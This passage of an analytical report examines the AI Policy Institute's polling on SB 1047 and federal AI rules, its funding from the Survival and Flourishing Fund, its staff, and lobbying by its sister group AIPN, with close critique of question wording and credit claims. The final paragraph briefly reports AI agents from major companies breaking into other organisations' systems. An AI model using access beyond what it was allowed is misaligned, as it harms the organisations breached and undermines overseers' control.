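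Their main question gave opponents a stronger case. It omitted the accusation of fear mongering, and respondents now read that the bill could cause "centralization of power within the AI industry" by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential even for AI safety research. The question also listed the bill's burdens, including audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. Some wording still favoured the bill, such as the supporters' reference to biological weapons and the official title, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act.

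The result was 62% to 25%, with 53% support among Republicans. Overall support was three points higher than in AIPI's July poll and eight points lower than in its late August poll. The difference from July is well within the range of chance, but the drop from August is larger than chance would normally produce. AIPI's earlier wording may have added several points in August, though it did not create the majority. The switch to likely voters could also have contributed to the drop.

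Support shrank as Colson and Ball gave respondents more to consider. When they presented further arguments, including that the federal government should handle long-term risks, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. They then named people and groups on each side. Supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a large union, and opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco. After that, 48% agreed more with supporters and 33% with opponents.

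Democrats moved the most, with 68% supporting the bill on the first question but only 50% siding with its supporters once they knew that Pelosi and Breed opposed it. Among Republicans, the figures were 53% and 47%. The questions also differed in other ways, so the names may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop fits the usual pattern that voters who know little about an issue follow politicians they trust, and it suggests that a longer public campaign by leading Democrats could have cut support further.

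The University of Southern California and two other universities, none with an apparent stake in the bill, polled 1,685 likely voters from September 12 to 25. USC's *State poll* (2024) also found majority support, with 56.9% in favour and 14.7% against. Both figures were lower than in the joint poll, and more than a quarter of respondents took neither side.

Ball's involvement in the joint poll makes it difficult to dismiss the 62% as a product of AIPI's phrasing, since as a critic of the bill he had good reason to object to loaded questions. Supporters treated the poll as conclusive. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author backed the bill, described it as a collaboration "between both sides to come up with a fair wording", but Ball was only one critic and did not speak for the Chamber or the technology companies.

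Ball seems not to have published an interpretation of the result, and AIPI's release contains no comment from him. His most relevant writing is an essay from after the veto, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. In it he urged AI safety advocates not to join forces with unions and other critics of technology, though he admitted that "public sentiment about AI" might make such an alliance the easiest path. He also thought that many of the actors who had endorsed SB 1047 knew little about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. The same may be true of many of the poll's respondents, though Ball did not say so. Someone who distrusts AI in general would probably support almost any bill described as a safety measure.

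The joint poll cannot rule this out, because AIPI reported no question about whether respondents had heard of SB 1047 before the survey. AIPI's July questionnaire and the Chamber's had no such question either, though 87% of the Chamber's respondents said they had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI in general. All these pollsters explained the bill before asking for an opinion, presumably because they expected few people to know it. Even with an explanation, 22% in July were unsure whether they supported it. Yet when AIPI asked the same people whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without offering "not sure", almost everyone answered, and 60% said it was just right.

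## Money, staff, lobbying and new polls, 2025 and 2026

By 2026 AIPI had seven named staff members, a budget of several million dollars and a sister group that lobbied Congress. Most of the money that outsiders can trace came from Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

### Grants and budget

Tallinn gave AIPI two grants in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). One, for $300,000, came through SFF's Initiative Committee, where he discusses possible grants with advisers and a few anonymous voters. SFF says the committee approaches groups itself and does not take applications. The other, for $142,000, came from SFF's main yearly round, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). In that round, evaluators called recommenders estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decides how far to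 defer to each recommender.

A year later, the same process brought AIPI $1,635,000 out of $34.3 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a larger total only for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*. That group's $2,035,000 included $500,000 that depended on matching donations from others. AIPI's money had no such condition, so its recommendation was the largest unconditional one on the list.

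SFF gave no reasons for the increase. In 2024 the six recommenders on its main track gave AIPI nothing, and all $142,000 came from three others on its "Freedom Track". In 2025 the main track recommended $958,000. None of the main-track recommenders SFF named in 2024 was among those it named in 2025, so the increase may be due as much to a change of recommenders as to what AIPI had done.

All three grants went to The Hack Foundation, the charity that runs the fiscal sponsor Hack Club Bank. AIPI therefore probably still had a sponsor in 2025, and the 501(c)(3) status it claims may be the sponsor's. A sponsored project does not file its own tax return, so outsiders would have to rely on the figures AIPI chooses to publish.

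The fullest figures are in AIPI's appeal for donations on Manifund. AIPI spent $1.12 million of charitable funds in 2025 and set a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026. It held about $1.8 million when it wrote the appeal. About 55% of the 2026 budget would go to core staff, about 20% to legal work, offices and travel, and the remaining quarter to polling, research and events.

AIPI wrote in the appeal that it had received about $2.3 million from SFF over the previous 12 months, but the two grants it itemised, $200,000 and $1,435,000, total $1,635,000, the same sum as in SFF's 2025 table. The remaining $665,000 or so could be a later grant, since SFF warns that its lists may lag behind its decisions, or it could be a mistake. On either figure, AIPI received more through SFF in a year than it spent in 2025, so its expansion depends heavily on one donor.

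### The team in 2026

Colson is still executive director. The president, Mark Beall, was the Pentagon's director for AI policy and co-wrote a State Department report on AI risks. Peter Wildeford, the head of policy, co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which also worked on AI policy in 2023. Daniel Eth, the director of strategy, studies whether AI that automates AI research could cause an "intelligence explosion", a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability.

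Min Goodman-Cheng runs communications after five years on Capitol Hill, most recently with the Senate Banking Committee under its Democratic chairman, Sherrod Brown. Jeff Starr runs operations and fundraising, and Philip Wieczorek is an associate who supports the senior staff. Nobody on the list has a job title in polling, although AIPI designs and runs its own surveys. The institute's About page names only Colson, so it doesn't show later arrivals or departures.

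### The AI Policy Network

AIPI said in October 2023 that it would start formal lobbying soon. The earliest known registration is for the AI Policy Network (AIPN), Colson's 501(c)(4), which the lobbying firm Skyline Capitol registered to represent from April 15, 2025. Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists the issue as awareness of advanced AI, including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". It is unclear when Colson founded AIPN.

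US law requires lobbyists to report their spending and the issues they lobby on every quarter. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, counted $264,000 in AIPN's own filings through September 2025 and another $85,000 in Skyline's, for a total of $349,000. That total may count some money twice, because an organisation's own reports should already include what it pays outside firms. Congress.wiki put Skyline's total at $130,000 across four filings.

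Even $349,000 is tiny by Washington standards. Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Starr wrote that AIPN needed a total of $1.17 million for 2025, had received $629,000 and had pledges for another $125,000, all from individuals he did not name.

AI Policy Network's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists six lobbyists for the first quarter of the year. Four had worked in Republican politics, including the former congressman Chris Stewart of Skyline, and two had worked for Democrats. Beall is not listed, although he directs AIPN's dealings with Congress. The law requires the report to name a person only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for the client.

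The report covers more than a dozen bills, including ones on tracking advanced chips, testing powerful models and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. It also covers funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI systems. AIPI's June 2026 poll then asked about some of the same measures, and found that 69% supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and 64% supported making CAISI permanent by law. The overlap suggests that AIPI's polling and AIPN's lobbying serve the same agenda.

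The two groups also share leaders. Colson runs both, and Beall, Eth and Starr have held posts at both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr* gives only Beall's AIPN title, President of Government Affairs. AIPI used the same title when it quoted him in a release about its own polls. Starr, who raises money for AIPI, signs AIPN's lobbying reports. Sharing leaders is legal, but AIPI and AIPN have not published how they divide salaries.

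### From "advocacy" to "independent research"

On an older version of its About page, the AI Policy Institute described itself as "a research and advocacy non-profit" that sought "political solutions" to catastrophic risks, and called showing voter support "essential to building the political will for effective policies". On the current page, it calls itself an "independent research organization" and says its polls help officials take account of public priorities. Other passages are identical, so the institute apparently removed the advocacy language on purpose.

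AIPI has not explained the change. The most likely reason is that it divided its work with AIPN, which the current page describes as the advocacy and lobbying group that Colson "separately" leads. Tax law did not require the edit. AIPI may also have wanted to look more neutral after opponents of SB 1047 dismissed favourable polls as biased. The date of the edit is unknown, so its timing cannot confirm either reason.

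AIPI's goal does not seem to have changed. In its 2026 appeal, it still described its mission as channelling "public concern into effective governance". It also still said that it polls "through collaborations with leading polling firms", though it designed and administered its June 2026 survey itself. AIPI could fairly be called "independent" in the sense that it takes no orders from AI companies, but it has a position on what its polls should lead to.

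### Credit for a change in Congress

AIPI told donors in 2026 that more than 30 members of Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI), superintelligence or loss of control without dismissing them. It wrote that very few people in or around Congress were discussing these subjects at the start of 2025, and it claimed "substantial credit for a sizable portion of this shift".

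AIPI's main evidence is Beall's testimony at a congressional hearing, after which Transformer wrote that lawmakers had shown awareness "unthinkable just months ago". AIPI did not name the 30 members or explain how it counted them, and a single respectful remark would apparently be enough for a member to count. Committees invite their witnesses, so the hearing was partly a result of interest that already existed.

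AIPN has better evidence of access. Starr reported more than two dozen private events, mostly dinners, with members of Congress in about a year, split about evenly between the parties. He also said that Representative Ted Lieu had shared Beall's post about briefing House Democrats on superintelligence. But Lieu had introduced his bill for an AI commission before AIPI launched, so he is a poor example of someone AIPI brought to the subject.

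Congress had many other reasons to pay attention. In January 2025, according to Legis1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly drew on American technology, raised alarm in both parties about export controls. Other groups were making similar arguments. Green-Lowe, the director of the Center for AI Policy, described its mission as persuading Congress directly to pass strong AI safety laws. Stewart co-founded another such group in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Public First Action*, so a member he persuaded could count as a success for either organisation. AI companies were lobbying too, and more than 100 organisations hired AI lobbyists for the first time in early 2026, according to a Bloomberg Law article reposted by Mehlman Consulting (2026).

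Two dozen long conversations plausibly changed some minds. To support the larger claim, AIPI would have to show which members first spoke about losing control of AI soon after meeting its staff, and how many did so without ever meeting them.

### The battleground polls

AIPI's first polls of 2026 covered close races that could decide control of Congress. It surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts from January 17 to 21, and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races from February 2 to 8. In both surveys, 81% preferred "regulatory guardrails" to no regulation, which 8% chose in the House districts and 6% in the Senate states, according to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026).

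The release also reported that 55% of voters in the Senate states were more concerned than excited about AI, while 19% were more excited. It left out the higher House figure, which the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) put at 65% more concerned, with 19% more excited.

### The June 2026 poll

AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters nationwide on June 10 and 11, using volunteers from online panels supplied by the company Cint. The margin of error was ±4.2 points. AIPI gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, which may be what it meant by "survey engagement" in 2024. As evidence for its method, it cited a 2023 study in which YouGov repeated some of its questions and got similar results. AIPI gave no figures from that study, which also cannot show that a sample drawn three years later was reliable.

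| Choice offered, June 2026 | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
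| No local data centres, or data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Local data centres with or without AI guardrails | 73% | 6% | 20% |

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the question behind the 78% result did not include one. Its wording, given in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), tells respondents that guardrails would address bioweapons and AI that evades human control, and does not mention cost, delay or competition with China. In questions that did include objections, support was lower but still a majority: 71% supported mandatory safety tests before release and 13% opposed them, while 59% supported government testing for national security risks and 23% opposed it.

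The ban would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe. It had 63% support when the only alternative was no regulation and 21% when mandatory standards were an option. AIPI concluded that the 63% were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry rather than calling for a ban. This conclusion is convincing and fits the results on slowing AI down, where support also fell once people could choose a moderate answer.

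Support for allowing no data centres in the respondent's community fell similarly, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative came with guardrails, including safety requirements and help for displaced workers. AIPI concluded that voters mainly oppose "data centers without rules". But the guardrails did not cover water, electricity or noise, which are common reasons for local opposition. In May, Gallup had found that 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*.

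AIPI also wrote that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures come from the one pairing in which respondents could not refuse a data centre. When they could refuse one, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the version with guardrails.

#### Did AIPI test the wording?

AIPI presented eight "framings" of federal oversight, with support from 59% to 78%, as proof that the majority did not come from the wording. Most of the eight describe different policies, so they show that many kinds of oversight are popular, but not that one proposal stays popular when reworded. AIPI also mentioned split-sample experiments, in which randomly chosen groups of respondents see different versions of a question. The toplines mark questions that only some respondents got, and no AI question is marked that way, so everyone apparently answered every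 version.

AIPI asked about export controls on AI in identical words in January and June, and support rose from 50% to 64%. Results for the other policy questions it repeated in the same or nearly the same words changed by five points or less. In January the export question was the first about AI, while in June it followed ten others, most of them about risks or safety rules. Those ten questions may have primed people to want restrictions, though five months of news and the different places polled could also explain the rise.

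The off-switch result, 86% to 6%, needs more caution than the rest. Like the 2023 result on technology executives, it came from an agree-or-disagree statement, and this one included no opposing argument. The same is true of the results in which 84% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

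#### Party differences and state laws

AIPI called partisan differences "negligible" and gave the widest gap as 11 points, on export controls, but its own topline results include wider gaps. Asked to choose between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points. The gap was 15 points when the choice was between a ban on local data centres and guardrails. The parties were much closer on mandatory standards, at 82% and 77%. They therefore seem to agree on moderate rules and differ more on prohibitions.

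Sixteen percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 50% would let states regulate until Congress passes a law. AIPI added the 20% and the 50% and reported that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. It could equally have added the 16% and the 50% and reported that 66% would accept an end to state authority once Congress acts. In the January House poll, which had no middle option, 33% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI.

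The poll did little to measure how much AI matters to voters. Seventy-four percent of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, but AIPI did not ask whether it would affect their own votes.

#### Concern in 2023 and 2026

In AIPI's June 2026 poll of likely voters, 56% were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited. In YouGov's July 2023 poll of registered voters, the figures were 62% and 21%. The apparent fall in concern probably means little, because the polls differed in population, panel and weighting. In 2026 the question also came after 13 others about AI and included a "not sure" answer, which 6% chose. Excluding those respondents, the result is about 60% to 19%, and chance could explain the remaining difference from 2023.

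In AIPI's own polls, the share of respondents who were concerned also ranged from 55% in the Senate states to 65% in the House districts within five months of 2026. Over the same three years, other pollsters found a clear rise in the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast.

The June survey appears to be the latest that AIPI had published by early December. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have faced scrutiny over AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Concern may therefore now be higher than AIPI's last figure.
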